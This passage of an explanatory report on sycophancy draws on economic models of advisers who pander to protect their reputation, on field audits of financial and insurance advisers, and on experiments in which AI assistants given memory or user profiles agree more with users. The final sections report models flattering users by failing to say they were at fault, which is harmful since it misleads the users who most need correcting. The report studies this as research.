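- If he says L, he gets 0.44 when nobody checks, and 0.8 × 0.56 on average when somebody does.
- If he says R, he gets 0.53 when nobody checks, and 0.2 × 0.56 on average when somebody does.

By saying R, he gains about 0.09 if the roof stays closed and loses about 0.33 if a builder opens it. If q is the chance that a builder opens it, the expected gain and loss are equal when 0.09(1 − q) = 0.33q, or q is about 0.21. So he stays honest only if the owner has at least about a one-in-five chance of learning the truth.

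The required amount of checking rises with the owner's confidence.

| Owner's probability for R | Reputation after unchecked R | Reputation after unchecked L | Checking needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 11% |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 21% |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 45% |

Most of the pressure to agree comes from the penalty for disagreeing. As the owner grows more confident, agreeing helps the surveyor's reputation only a little more, but disagreeing hurts it much more. A surveyor who shared her initial leaning would also be harder to keep honest. With a prior of 0.7, an L signal would leave him only 63% sure that she was wrong, and he would need a 38% chance of being checked to report it honestly.

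The same two conditions appear in other models. Hörner and Onuchic (2026) note in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* that the media companies in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model pander most when their audience has little access to other sources. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins find that employees competing for promotion agree with a supervisor too readily when her prior opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards. As a remedy, a firm in their model may raise the prize for promotion, while one in Prendergast's may drop incentive pay altogether.

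Advisers, human or artificial, often give answers that are hard to check. Someone who asks whether she was right to leave a job, or whether a business plan is any good, may not find out for years, and by then other causes will have affected the result, whereas someone who asks why a program won't run can test the answer in a minute. If an adviser cares about looking competent, the model predicts more pandering when answers are hard to check, at least when the person asking has firm opinions.

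### Who loses when clients allow for pandering

The 21% threshold depends on the owner taking every report as honest. If she knows that ordinary surveyors pander, R will impress her less. If they all said R every time, only experts would say L, so L would prove that a surveyor was an expert. Ordinary surveyors would then want to say L too. So they can't all pander all the time, at least to an owner who knows what they are doing.

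If checking is very rare, the balance comes when they say R after about one in five L signals. They then say R 70% of the time, just as experts do, so the owner learns nothing about a surveyor from his answer. The table below shows how often she hears the truth in each case, averaged over roofs using her 0.7 as the true frequency.

| | Roof needs replacing (she is right) | Roof can be left (she is wrong) | Average |
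|---|---|---|---|
| Every surveyor is honest | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Surveyors pander and she allows for it | 92% | 82% | 89% |
| Surveyors pander and she thinks they are honest | 100% | 50% | 85% |

The average loss from pandering is small, but it falls entirely on owners who were wrong, who had the most to gain from asking. Owners who were right hear the truth more often than before. A study that measured only average accuracy, on questions where most people's beliefs are right, could therefore miss most of the harm.

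The last row shows that the outcome depends heavily on whether clients understand their advisers. An owner who trusts every surveyor has only an even chance of being corrected when she is wrong, because only the experts will correct her.

### When the adviser doesn't know what the client thinks

So far, the surveyor has known which way the owner leans. Suppose instead that he doesn't, and that half of owners give R a probability of 0.7 while the other half give L a probability of 0.7. If he says R and nobody checks, his reputation is 0.53 with owners who lean toward R and 0.44 with those who lean toward L, for an average of about 0.49. Saying L gives the same average. He can't gain by pandering because he doesn't know which answer the owner would prefer. If there is any chance that the owner will learn the truth, he does better by reporting his signal.

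This is the theoretical reason to think memory can make an AI assistant less honest. If a homeowner asks a neutral question about photographs of her roof, an assistant without memory is like the surveyor who doesn't know the client's opinion, while one with a saved note such as "thinks her roof needs replacing" is like the surveyor who does. The photographs are the same in both cases, and so is the assistant's wish to look competent, if it has one, but only the assistant with the note knows which answer will look competent to her.

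An imperfect note has a smaller effect. If the adviser's guess about the owner's leaning is right three times in four, the gain from pandering halves, and a 12% chance of checking is enough to keep him honest. A stored note also changes little when people reveal their opinion in the question, as they often do ("my roof has had it, hasn't it?"). In this model, memory matters most when the user asks neutrally but has a firm opinion that she has mentioned before.

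Several assumptions carry the argument:

- The adviser cares what this particular client thinks of his competence. For a language model, the equivalent is training that favours answers that users find competent.
- He gives a bare answer. A real surveyor can photograph the sound timbers, and an assistant can explain its reasoning or cite a source, which gives the client something besides agreement to judge by.
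- The chance of checking is the same whichever answer he gives. In practice an owner who replaces the roof may discover that the old one was fine, while one who leaves it may not learn anything until it leaks.
- He doesn't care whether she ends up with a good roof. An adviser who cared even moderately about that would need less checking.

Relaxing the second or fourth assumption would usually make the adviser more honest. The example therefore shows how memory could cause pandering in an adviser with no other fault, but it gives little indication of how much pandering to expect from a real assistant.

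### Advice that comes in degrees

The surveyor can give only two answers, which makes honesty look easier than it is. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies an expert whose signal can take any value on a scale. It proves that full honesty is almost never possible, even though the client always learns the truth afterwards and uses it to judge how accurate the expert's information was.

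One application is an analyst who advises an investor about a share. Suppose everyone expects a return of about 4%, and the analyst's research points to 20%. He knows that his research is imperfect, so his best guess is lower, say 12%. If the investor thinks he is reporting the raw result of his research, she will judge him by how close the number he reports comes to the actual return. He will therefore report 12%, because 20% would probably be further from the actual return and make his research look poor.

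An investor who learns that her adviser halves the distance between her own estimate and his research can double it again, reading 12% as 20%. But then he can say 8%, which she will read as 12%. She can't reliably recover his research with any fixed rule, because whatever rule she uses gives him a reason to shade his figures again.

The investor can still believe a less precise message. In a standard version of the model, the analyst can credibly tell her whether his research points above or below what everyone expected. *Professional Advice* (1999), an earlier paper by the same two economists, describes this as conveying the direction of the information but not its intensity. The client in the fund example also ended up with only "a little" or "a lot", but that was because the adviser earned a commission. The analyst earns no commission and doesn't care what the investor buys.

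The proof covers nearly every combination of prior beliefs and preferences. Where honest reporting is possible, an arbitrarily small change in either can make it impossible. Ottaviani and Sørensen give two special cases that allow full honesty. In one, the expert's signal is either exactly right or pure noise, so any altered report would certainly be wrong. In the other, nobody has any prior information about the answer, so the expert has no expected value to shade the report toward. This second case resembles the surveyor who can't tell which way the owner leans, except that here nobody has a leaning.

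A yes-or-no answer allows more honesty because a small temptation isn't enough to make an adviser reverse it. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this an artifact of having only a few possible signals. In their two-signal version, the adviser doesn't know how able he is and the client always learns the truth afterwards. With surveyors who are right 90% of the time on average, as in the roof example, the surveyors would answer honestly unless the owner was already more than 90% sure of one answer. If she was, no surveyor could credibly tell her anything. On a continuous scale, an adviser can shade his answer slightly at almost no risk, so he will do it even if he is certain the client will check.

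AI assistants seldom answer with a bare yes or no, so they can pander by softening an answer rather than reversing it. An assistant can say that a plan has "some risks" when "serious risks" would be accurate, or put a problem in the fourth paragraph when it belongs in the first. Checking whether the assistant was right would catch a reversed answer much more easily than a softened one.

As in the fund example, a client who allows for the shading loses information but isn't misled on average. Future clients also learn less about the analyst's ability. If he values reputation in proportion to his expected ability, he neither gains nor loses from shading on average, because investors allow for it. He still shades because he would look worse if he alone were honest while investors expected him to shade.

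*Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, reports a laboratory test of the theory that varied how uncertain the truth was and what evaluators believed about the people reporting to them. Participants reported more truthfully when there was more uncertainty, as the theory predicts, because a weak prior gives them less to agree with. They were also more truthful when evaluators assumed that everyone reported honestly, which the theory also predicts. Other parts of their behaviour didn't fit standard theory.

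### Advisers who disagree to look able

A wish to look competent can also push advisers away from the client's opinion. Suppose the analyst knows how good his research is, and the investor expects him to report his best guess rather than his raw result. If the research points to 20%, an able analyst trusts it and says 16%, while a weak one stays closer to the general expectation and says 8%. The investor therefore sees a bold prediction as a sign of ability, which gives the weak analyst a reason to exaggerate. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that this incentive exists in a standard version of their model.

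Canice Prendergast, who wrote about yes men, also co-wrote with Lars Stole one of the main papers on the opposite behaviour. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996) describes managers who exaggerate what they have learned in order to look like fast learners. In Gilat Levy's *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (2004), decision makers go against the prevailing view to show that they know better. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that exaggeration survives in Prendergast and Stole's model partly because the expert makes the decision himself and his evaluator never learns the truth.

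In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu use one model to explain both obedience and defiance. A person may follow an instruction that contradicts his own evidence simply because the instruction contains information, which is sensible rather than servile. But if he alone knows how accurate his evidence is, he may defy the instruction to appear competent.

Whether advisers pander or contradict therefore depends partly on what clients expect of them. In the roof example with little checking, an owner who thought that ordinary surveyors pandered after more than a fifth of L signals would be more impressed by L than by R, and the surveyors' incentive would reverse. Something similar could happen with AI assistants if enough users hear about sycophancy and come to see agreement as a sign of a poor model. A developer might then find that its assistant looks cleverer when it contradicts users a little.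 This would be no more honest than pandering, since the assistant would be contradicting people who were right.

But exaggeration also has limits. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, the more able experts shade their advice toward the expected answer more often, because they send the same message as weaker colleagues whose opinions are less extreme.

### Whether to state an opinion before asking

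These models mostly suggest that a client who wants to know what an adviser thinks should not reveal her own opinion until he has answered. A post on Overcoming Bias draws this conclusion from Prendergast's model. A manager who announced her estimate first would lose her only means of rewarding effort, because anyone could repeat it back to her. Real managers often announce theirs first anyway, and the post suggests that they may want to display dominance, or that their own superiors will judge them by whether their staff agree with them.

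A client can also use her private opinion to test an adviser. Hörner and Onuchic model a judge who has to pick out the expert from two speakers, one of whom knows nothing. She has rough knowledge of the subject, and can catch the ignorant speaker when he says something that this knowledge rules out. The test works only because he doesn't know what she knows, since he could otherwise always choose an answer that fitted.

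A client who hides her opinion from an adviser may also hide useful evidence. The homeowner may have seen water coming through the ceiling last winter, which would help a surveyor who inspects the roof in a dry summer. She can tell him about the water without telling him that she thinks the roof needs replacing. She could also wait for his answer, then give her opinion and ask him where she has gone wrong. He might then change his answer to agree with her, but she would have heard the first one and could ask what changed his mind.

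With an AI assistant, the order of the conversation protects her only if the software hasn't already supplied her opinion from memory.

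## Advisers who agree in order to close the sale: field audits

An adviser paid on commission has a simpler reason to agree with a client than wanting to look unbiased or competent. If he disagrees, she may not buy. Account statements don't show whether he gives in to this pressure, because they list what a client bought but not what she believed beforehand. Economists have therefore used audit studies, field experiments in which trained people pose as clients with assigned characteristics and record the advice they get. The researchers choose the beliefs each person presents, so if advisers treat groups with different beliefs differently, the beliefs are the most likely cause.

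### Four portfolios in Boston

*The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) reports on 284 visits auditors made to financial advisers in the Boston area between April and August 2008. Each auditor brought one of four portfolios.

| Portfolio | Visits | What the auditor asked about | What would pay the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% in sectors with high recent returns | 103 | Putting more into those sectors | Agreeing |
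| 30% in the employer's shares | 62 | Putting more into those shares | Correcting the client |
| Index funds | 49 | Investing in index funds | Talking the client out of it |
| Cash and bank deposits | 70 | General advice | Selling almost any fund |

An index fund holds a whole market at low cost, while an active fund's manager picks investments and charges more. Most academic research favours index funds for ordinary investors, so the index client was right, and the clients chasing past returns or loyal to an employer's shares were wrong.

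Advisers recommended active funds in 142 of the visits and index funds in 21. They were 28 percentage points less likely to encourage the index client to carry on than the return-chaser. This estimate is imprecise because only 49 auditors played the index client. *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs* (Schoar 2025), an MIT talk that reprints the estimates, gives a standard error of 11 points, so the true gap could be from about 7 to 50 points. Advisers were also about 40 points more likely to actively discourage the index client than the return-chaser.

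The client with the employer's shares is much like the 61-year-old whose savings are in her own company. An adviser who cared only about fees would have discouraged her from keeping the shares, because he could then have sold her funds. The advisers' actual responses were mixed. They encouraged her about 17 percentage points less often than the return-chaser, but discouraged her only 11 points more often, and the 11-point difference could be chance. In Schoar's figures, advisers discouraged the shares 30 points more often than return-chasing when clients had about $50,000 to invest, but only 6 points more often when they had about $100,000. This would happen if advisers were more reluctant to contradict clients with bigger accounts, but each group contains only about 100 visits, so the difference between them may well be noise.

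These advisers often disagreed with their clients. Schoar reports that in a later sample of 456 visits in Boston and New York, advisers suggested changing the client's strategy in 67% of visits and encouraged more of the same in 13%. Some of this is unsurprising, since an auditor who holds only cash and asks how to invest is inviting a change. But advisers also challenged the clients who held index funds, whose strategy was sound. By the standards researchers now apply to AI models, telling those clients to switch would count as inappropriate pushback. The Boston advisers went along with a mistaken belief mainly when doing so benefited them, so the study is better evidence of self-interest than of pandering.

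The larger sample otherwise looks much like the original. Advisers recommended active funds in half of the visits and index funds in a tenth. Schoar's estimates of how advisers treated each portfolio still come from 204 of the earlier visits. Most advisers asked about age (85%), occupation (82%) and income (79%), so they had information about the client's needs.

The auditors mostly liked the advice they received. After 200 of the original 284 visits (70%), the auditor said they would return to the same adviser with real money, and the share was the same in the larger sample. Advisers evidently lost few customers by giving poor advice. In a statement published by the House Oversight Democrats, Schoar said that honest advisers may struggle to compete if badly informed clients are drawn to exaggerated claims.

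Schoar reports that the effects were stronger among brokers, which limits how far the results apply to advisers in general. In the United States in those years, brokers who earned fees on what they sold had looser legal duties than fiduciary advisers, who must put the client's interests first. The results are still relevant to ordinary savers, who often get their advice from brokers and may not know which kind of adviser they are talking to.

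### Why term insurance is the better buy

Researchers can judge advice as bad only when it is clear what good advice would be. A European exercise with 1,200 visits judged almost 60% of the advice unsuitable, partly because it counted any recommendation of shares or mutual funds as too risky, a standard few economists would accept. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) make this criticism in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* and chose to study life insurance in India, where the right advice is unusually clear.

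Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a fixed period. Whole life and endowment policies, which the study treats together as "whole" insurance, combine cover with savings and also pay a sum if the customer survives. A customer can build the same thing by buying term insurance and saving the difference in price. Anagol and colleagues worked this out for a popular policy from the Life Insurance Corporation of India, the state-owned market leader, as sold to a man of 35:

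- The endowment policy costs 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years and gives 25 years of cover, starting at 500,000 rupees.
- A term policy with 500,000 rupees of cover for the same 25 years costs 2,767 rupees a year.
- The customer who buys term can put the remaining 22,419 rupees a year into government savings certificates, which guaranteed 8%, and later draw on them for the last nine premiums.

With term insurance plus savings, his family gets 23% more than the endowment policy pays if he dies at 45, and more than twice as much if he dies just before the policy ends. If he lives, he has about 50% more. The main reason is that the insurer's yearly bonus doesn't compound. A 4% bonus on 625,000 rupees adds 500,000 over twenty years, while compound growth at the same rate would add about 744,000. A private insurer's ten-year policy did even worse against term insurance plus savings, which gave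 roughly ten times the cover and left a surviving customer with 23% more cash.

The one respectable defence of whole insurance is that it penalizes people who stop paying. A customer who lets his policy lapse in the first three years gets nothing back, and someone who can't otherwise make himself save might want that penalty. Anagol and colleagues doubt that this explains the product's popularity, since other Indian savings schemes also lock money away and pay more, but they still included the possibility in their experiment.

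Agents had a strong financial incentive to sell whole insurance instead of term. One bank capped first-year commissions at 35% of the premium for whole policies and 25% for term. At those rates, an agent would earn about 8,800 rupees on the endowment policy and 690 on the term policy, given the premiums above.

### Separating the need from the belief

In 60 pilot visits, auditors said they wanted cover against risk and preferred to save in a bank. Agents recommended term insurance in 9% of those visits. The main experiment then independently varied the need each auditor expressed and the product he leaned toward. Half of the auditors expressed a need for term insurance, saying they worried about their families and wanted cover "at an affordable cost". The other half gave agents a plausible reason to recommend whole insurance, saying "I do not have the discipline to save on my own." Each auditor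 also said he had heard that one of the two products, term or whole, might be good for him, and suggested exploring it. An auditor could therefore need one product and lean toward the other. If an agent's job is to match clients to products, only the need should affect what he recommends.

| What the auditor said | Agent included term insurance | Agent recommended only term | Amount of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
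| Had heard that term was good (rather than whole) | +10 points | +2 points | about +13% |
| Needed cheap cover (rather than help with saving) | +12 points | +1.5 points | about +17% |

The 1.5-point effect could be chance. In the other columns, a client's remark about something he had heard influenced the agents almost as much as explicitly stating his need. His belief also had about the same effect whether or not it fitted that need. This matters most for the auditors who said they couldn't save on their own, because whole insurance was arguably the right product for them and also paid the agent more. Self-interest alone would have led agents to correct a client who favored term, yet they were still more likely to add term if he had heard good things about it. Anagol and colleagues call this catering, the audit studies' word for pandering to a client's existing belief.

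Agents might instead have taken the remark as a clue about the client's needs. Anagol and colleagues reply that the remark should then have counted for less when it contradicted what the client had just said about those needs, and they found no sign that it did. This answer is reasonable but not decisive, because an experiment can easily miss a moderate difference of that kind. The auditor also only mentioned a product and asked to explore it, so an agent who then proposed it was partly answering the question. Some of the 10 points is therefore probably ordinary responsiveness, though a client with real convictions might have moved the agents further.

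The agents mostly catered by adding term insurance to a whole policy, seldom by replacing one with the other. Their commissions can explain this. At the rates above, selling term alone earns about 8% of what the endowment policy earns, so an agent would earn more on average by proposing the endowment policy with a one-in-ten chance of a sale than by proposing term with a certain sale. Adding term costs him little. If a client has 28,000 rupees a year to spend and the agent moves 2,767 of them from whole to term insurance, his commission falls from 9,800 rupees to about 9,520. He comes out ahead if the change raises the chance of a sale from 50% to 51.5%.

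The agents seemed to start from what a client could pay. When the client needed term insurance and had heard it was good, agents who recommended it proposed 2.3 million rupees of cover for about 31,000 rupees a year, while agents who recommended whole life insurance proposed 522,000 rupees of cover for about 28,000 a year. Clients with the same incomes and families were quoted similar premiums for cover that differed by a factor of more than four.

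However, catering accounts for only a small part of the bad advice. Among clients who needed term insurance, 74% of agents recommended only whole insurance and 5% recommended only term. One agent asked a client who wanted term, "Are you planning on killing yourself?" Another said that term insurance was not for women. A client who said he had heard good things about term insurance could shift the odds by about ten points, but most clients would have got the wrong product whatever they believed.

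The design would suit an assistant with memory. A researcher could store a user's need and her opinion as separate entries, vary each independently, and see which has the larger effect on the answer. A test that varies only the opinion can show that the assistant panders, but not whether the user's opinion affects the answer more than her need does.

### Rivals, disclosure and better-informed clients

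The Indian experiment also varied the source of the client's belief. Half of the auditors said they had heard about the product from a friend, and the rest said they had heard about it from another agent they were thinking of buying from. On average, the source made no clear difference to whether agents recommended term insurance. But it did matter where correction would have helped most, when a client needed term but had heard that whole was good. In that case, agents were about 10 percentage points more likely to include term if the client had heard this from a rival agent rather than a friend.

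This is weak evidence for the broad claim of market discipline in the abstract of the 2013 draft. The effect appeared in only one of four combinations of need and belief, and even then agents added term insurance to the proposal without dropping whole insurance. The client's mistaken belief also came from the rival agent, so an agent who contradicted the client was contradicting a competitor. Anagol and colleagues suggest that the agent could show competence by recommending something the rival hadn't. This resembles the adviser who disagrees to look competent, though here the disagreement happened to benefit the client.

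A change in Indian law allowed a test of disclosure by requiring agents, from 1 July 2010, to reveal their commission on unit-linked policies, which are whole life insurance with the savings invested in shares. Before that date, agents recommended these policies to 80 to 90% of the auditors who asked about them. In the following weeks, they did so 40 to 65% of the time. With controls for the auditor, the place and the type of insurer, the drop was 19 percentage points. The clients were no better off, because agents did not recommend term insurance more often but moved to ordinary whole life policies, which had equally generous commissions that they did not have to disclose.

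The timing of the law wasn't randomised, and the auditors met more agents of the state insurer after it than before. Among private insurers' agents alone, the drop wasn't statistically clear. Still, the drop was abrupt, and it is hard to explain by a change in agents' views on the merits of unit-linked policies. Some auditors also asked directly about commission charges, but this had no detectable effect on what agents recommended.

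In the last experiment, all auditors said they wanted as much cover as possible and no investment. Half said they knew the types of policy, and half said they didn't understand them very well. Agents were 10 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendations to the knowledgeable clients, though the result barely meets the loosest conventional standard of significance. They were again no more likely to recommend term alone. Agents may have thought that false claims wouldn't work on informed clients, or guessed that such clients would want term.

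Anagol and colleagues published the final version in 2017. Its abstract keeps the draft's central findings that agents mostly recommended unsuitable products, catered to mistaken beliefs, and responded to a disclosure rule by switching to products it didn't cover. It gives more prominence to agents maximising premiums and adds a follow-up survey of agents on whether poor advice came from commissions or limited knowledge. It drops the claim about competition, and neither abstract mentions the clients' sophistication. The results on competition and sophistication were the shakiest in the draft, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on them.

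### Self-interest, fear and honest mistakes

An adviser could leave a client's mistake uncorrected for at least three reasons. He may earn more from the mistake, fear losing the client, or share her belief. These explanations predict different behaviour across clients.

| Client | If he sells what pays most | If he avoids disagreement | If he sincerely believes in the costlier product | What advisers did |
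|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, chasing past returns | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Encouraged this client most |
| Boston, index funds | Argues | Agrees | Argues | Argued |
| Boston, employer's shares | Argues | Agrees | Argues | Wavered |
| India, needs help saving, has heard term is good | Whole only | Adds term | Whole only | Added term more often |

No single explanation fits all the findings. Fear of disagreement can't explain why advisers in Boston told clients with sensible index portfolios to change them. Neither profit nor sincere belief explains why Indian agents were more likely to recommend a product that paid them less when a client had heard good things about it. The most likely explanation is that advisers push the profitable product on everybody but defer to the client's opinion when doing so costs them little.

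Two columns of the table contain identical predictions, because an adviser who believes in expensive products behaves the same way with clients as one who sells such products cynically. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to see what advisers do when no client is involved. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, looked at how Canadian advisers invested their own money and found that they typically invest just as they advise their clients to. They trade often, chase past returns, buy expensive active funds and diversify too little.

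A 2018 draft by Linnainmaa and colleagues uses records from two firms, covering nearly half a million clients and the personal portfolios of 3,276 advisers from 1999 to 2013. The advisers' own funds charged an average of 2.43% a year, and their clients' funds charged 2.36%. After fees, both groups earned about 3% a year less than comparable passive investments. When an adviser's portfolio differed from his clients', he usually held funds with even higher fees and even stronger past returns, and the average adviser would have made more money by copying his clients.

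It seems unlikely that advisers held bad funds as a sales tactic, so that they could tell clients they owned them too. Clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if he chose to show it, and advisers kept investing the same way after they left the industry, when they presumably had no clients to impress.

This is strong evidence of sincere error among these advisers, so some of the Boston advisers who pushed active funds on clients with index funds probably thought they were helping. The evidence from India is less clear. Anagol and colleagues note that the official study guide for agents there described whole insurance as a product that nothing else could replicate, so agents may have been passing on what they had learned. But when a law required agents to disclose their commission on unit-linked policies, they stopped recommending those policies within days, too quickly for a better understanding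 of insurance to explain the change.

Commissions could also affect who becomes an adviser and who stays one. Linnainmaa and colleagues raise the possibility that firms with poor incentives hire people whose advice is sincere but expensive. They don't think this happened at their two firms, whose advisers were more like franchisees than employees, but even there an adviser stayed in business only if he could attract and keep enough clients. An adviser who sincerely believes in costly funds will earn more from each client than one who doesn't, and he can recommend them with a clear conscience. Training a language model on users' approval might similarly preserve whatever habits pleased people, even if the model has no better answer that it is holding back.

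In the Indian results, though, sincere error could explain why three-quarters of agents recommended only whole life insurance to people who needed term insurance, but not why agents' advice shifted by ten points depending on what the client had heard.

### What disagreement costs an adviser

If advisers hold back because they fear losing clients, it matters whether clients actually think less of an adviser who contradicts them. Schoar and Sun (2025), in *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*, tested this in a 2012 experiment with people recruited through Boston-area employers. They first asked participants about their beliefs and classed each one as favouring either active investing or cheap index funds. Each participant then watched a short, randomly assigned video in which an actor playing an adviser argued for one of the two strategies, so about half heard advice against their own opinion.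 Working advisers helped write the scripts.

Participants rated advice that contradicted their beliefs about 0.6 points lower on a nine-point scale, or roughly a third of a standard deviation. They rated index advice, which was the better advice, higher than active advice by about the same amount. The two effects would therefore have roughly cancelled out for an adviser who recommended index funds to people sceptical of them.

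Yet clients can evidently mark an adviser down for disagreeing with them and still follow the advice. People who initially favoured active investing moved strongly toward index funds after a video that argued for them, while people who initially favoured index funds moved only about half as far toward active investing after a video that argued for it. Participants also chose which fund a $3,000 lottery prize would be invested in if they won. Among those who initially favoured active investing, the index video made people about 58 percentage points more likely to choose an index fund than the active video did. Among those who initially favoured index funds, the active video raised the share choosing an active fund by 47 percentage points.

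That is a problem for anyone who judges advisers by client ratings. Clients rate advisers slightly higher for agreeing with them, and their ratings don't reflect it when an adviser has changed their minds for the better. But viewers' ratings of the adviser's likability didn't depend on whether he had agreed with them, so they weren't simply disliking the person who contradicted them.

Participants who knew a good deal about finance rated index advice above other advice and changed their beliefs only in response to it. Those who knew less gave all the advice similar ratings and moved toward whichever strategy they had heard about. An adviser therefore risks little by contradicting a client who knows little about finance and should have no need to pander to her, but he can easily mislead her. People who were confident of their own knowledge were the harshest on advice that conflicted with their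 beliefs, so advisers have the most reason to agree with confident clients. The surveyor in the roof example faced the same pressure from an owner who was nearly certain.

Participants also considered the adviser's motives. When the adviser in the video said he charged a flat fee, they rated his advice about half a point higher and moved further toward his view than when he said he earned commission.

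The experiment probably understates how much advisers lose in practice by disagreeing with clients. The adviser in the video didn't know what the viewer thought, so he wasn't contradicting her personally. The viewer had no money with him and couldn't take her business elsewhere. When clients can choose between two advisers, a small difference in ratings might decide who gets the account, and the adviser who loses it has no further chance to persuade the client.

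### One meeting and many

An audit records an unusual moment, when the adviser is meeting a stranger who isn't yet a client. The Indian agents tried to close the sale on the first visit, in meetings that lasted about 35 minutes. Pressure to be agreeable may be greatest at that point, and an adviser could plan to win the client first and correct her later. He could also become less frank as the account grows and he has more to lose. The auditors in India never returned to the same agent, and single visits can't show which of these happens.

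An assistant with memory is more like an adviser in his tenth year with a client than one at a first meeting, so evidence on long relationships matters here, but there is much less of it. The Canadian records come closest, since they follow real clients for up to 14 years. Linnainmaa and colleagues found that clients of the same adviser invested alike. The adviser's identity explained more about a client's portfolio than her age, income, risk tolerance and financial knowledge did. If advisers gradually bent to their clients, we would expect the clients of a single adviser to end up with quite different portfolios, each reflecting the client's own ideas.

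The resemblance could arise because like-minded people choose the same adviser. To check, Linnainmaa and colleagues looked at clients who had to change advisers because the old one had died or retired, and found that advisers do affect how their clients invest. Clients' purchases also tended to coincide with their own adviser's purchases, and rarely with other advisers'. So over the long run, these clients seem to have followed their advisers more than the reverse.

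This doesn't rule out pandering in long relationships. Stable differences between clients mattered too, even after allowing for the adviser, and some of these may have been opinions that the adviser gave way to, but the records don't include what anybody believed. They do suggest that the advisers made little use of what they knew about clients, even facts that affect a client's needs, such as age and tolerance for risk. Uniform advice was probably a greater risk to these firms' clients than pandering.

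Anagol and colleagues cite a laboratory study of dental care by Schwartz and others, in which participants recognised that a second opinion could be valuable but were reluctant to seek one if they already had a relationship with their dentist. Such loyalty could make an adviser more honest, because he can contradict a client without losing her over one disagreement. But it also makes her less likely to hear a second opinion that might have shown her he was wrong.

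## What memory and user profiles do to an assistant's answers

Because a language model can start fresh each time, researchers can ask it the same question with and without a memory or profile of the user and compare the answers. A financial adviser can meet each client for the first time only once, so audit studies of advisers compare different people playing similar parts. Most teams that tested models this way found that they agreed with users more when they had a memory or profile. The teams' figures range from almost no change to failure on nearly every question, and much of that range comes from how they built their tests.

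### Two weeks of real conversations

The most realistic material comes from Jain and colleagues, who recruited 38 students at American colleges. For two weeks the students asked their everyday questions to a chatbot that ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and had each person's whole history in its context. They asked an average of 90 questions each, about things like coursework, code, food, travel and stress. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, giving them either these histories or short memory profiles distilled from them.

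The advice questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Jain and colleagues picked ten posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and rewrote them so that any of the students could plausibly have asked them. They counted an answer as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. A second model graded the answers, matching the majority verdict of three human annotators on 81.5% of the answers the annotators checked.

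| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |

The memory profile had the largest effect for three of the five models. A 45-point increase would take Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% sycophantic answers to about 75%. GPT 5.1's answers didn't clearly change with either kind of context. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed with full conversations but not with a profile. However, some long histories made it produce gibberish, and the researchers left out 38% of them.

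These increases can't all have come from models learning what a particular user wanted to hear. In three models, agreement rose by 5 to 15 points when the added conversations were synthetic exchanges about facts and writing that contained nothing about the user. In the two models where the researchers could check, the increase also didn't depend on how well the model could describe the student's personality. The profiles, unlike the raw conversations, came with a prompt that told the model to personalize its answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information in the profiles. A model told to tailor its reply to someone who has just asked "Was I wrong?" could easily reassure them.

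On political topics, by contrast, conversation history made no clear difference on average to how close students found the models' explanations to their own views. Jain and colleagues asked two of the models to explain one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes. Each student saw two explanations per subject, one written with their conversation history and one without, and rated on a four-point scale how close each came to their views.

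The explanations did come closer to the student's views when the model could work out her politics. Students judged GPT 4.1 Mini's description of their views reasonably accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. A model with a very accurate picture of the student's views wrote explanations a quarter to half a point closer to them than a model that could infer nothing. This evidence is only correlational, because the study did not randomly assign how well the models understood each student. A student who rated the model's guess generously may also have been generous in rating how well its explanations matched her views.

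The two results are consistent. Almost everyone who asks whether they were wrong hopes to hear "no", so a model can please them without any information about them. On immigration, a model needs information about which side the user is on before it can favor that side, as the surveyor did in the roof example.

### A stranger's profile

Adding a profile makes the input longer and more personal in tone, and it also gives the assistant facts about the user. The economic models concern only the facts, because an adviser who panders needs to know what the client thinks. A good test of that explanation is to give the assistant a stranger's profile, which has the same form and a similar tone but doesn't describe the person asking. If that raised agreement as much as the user's own profile did, the user's prior beliefs would not explain the increase.

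Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran this test on 14 models. They generated 3,298 messages on behalf of 953 invented people. Each message was designed to draw unwarranted agreement, and the models received them under 13 conditions. The longest conditions added 32,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 24,000 words.

| What the model received before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
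| The right one-paragraph profile | +6.97 points |
| The right profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.53 points |
| The right profile, then long unrelated text on maths, science and coding | +2.42 points |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Somebody else's profile | little change |
| The long unrelated text alone | −1.45 points |

The user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A stranger's profile had little effect, so the form of a profile doesn't cause the problem. Neither does the amount of text, since adding text alone slightly reduced agreement. The roof example predicts this pattern.

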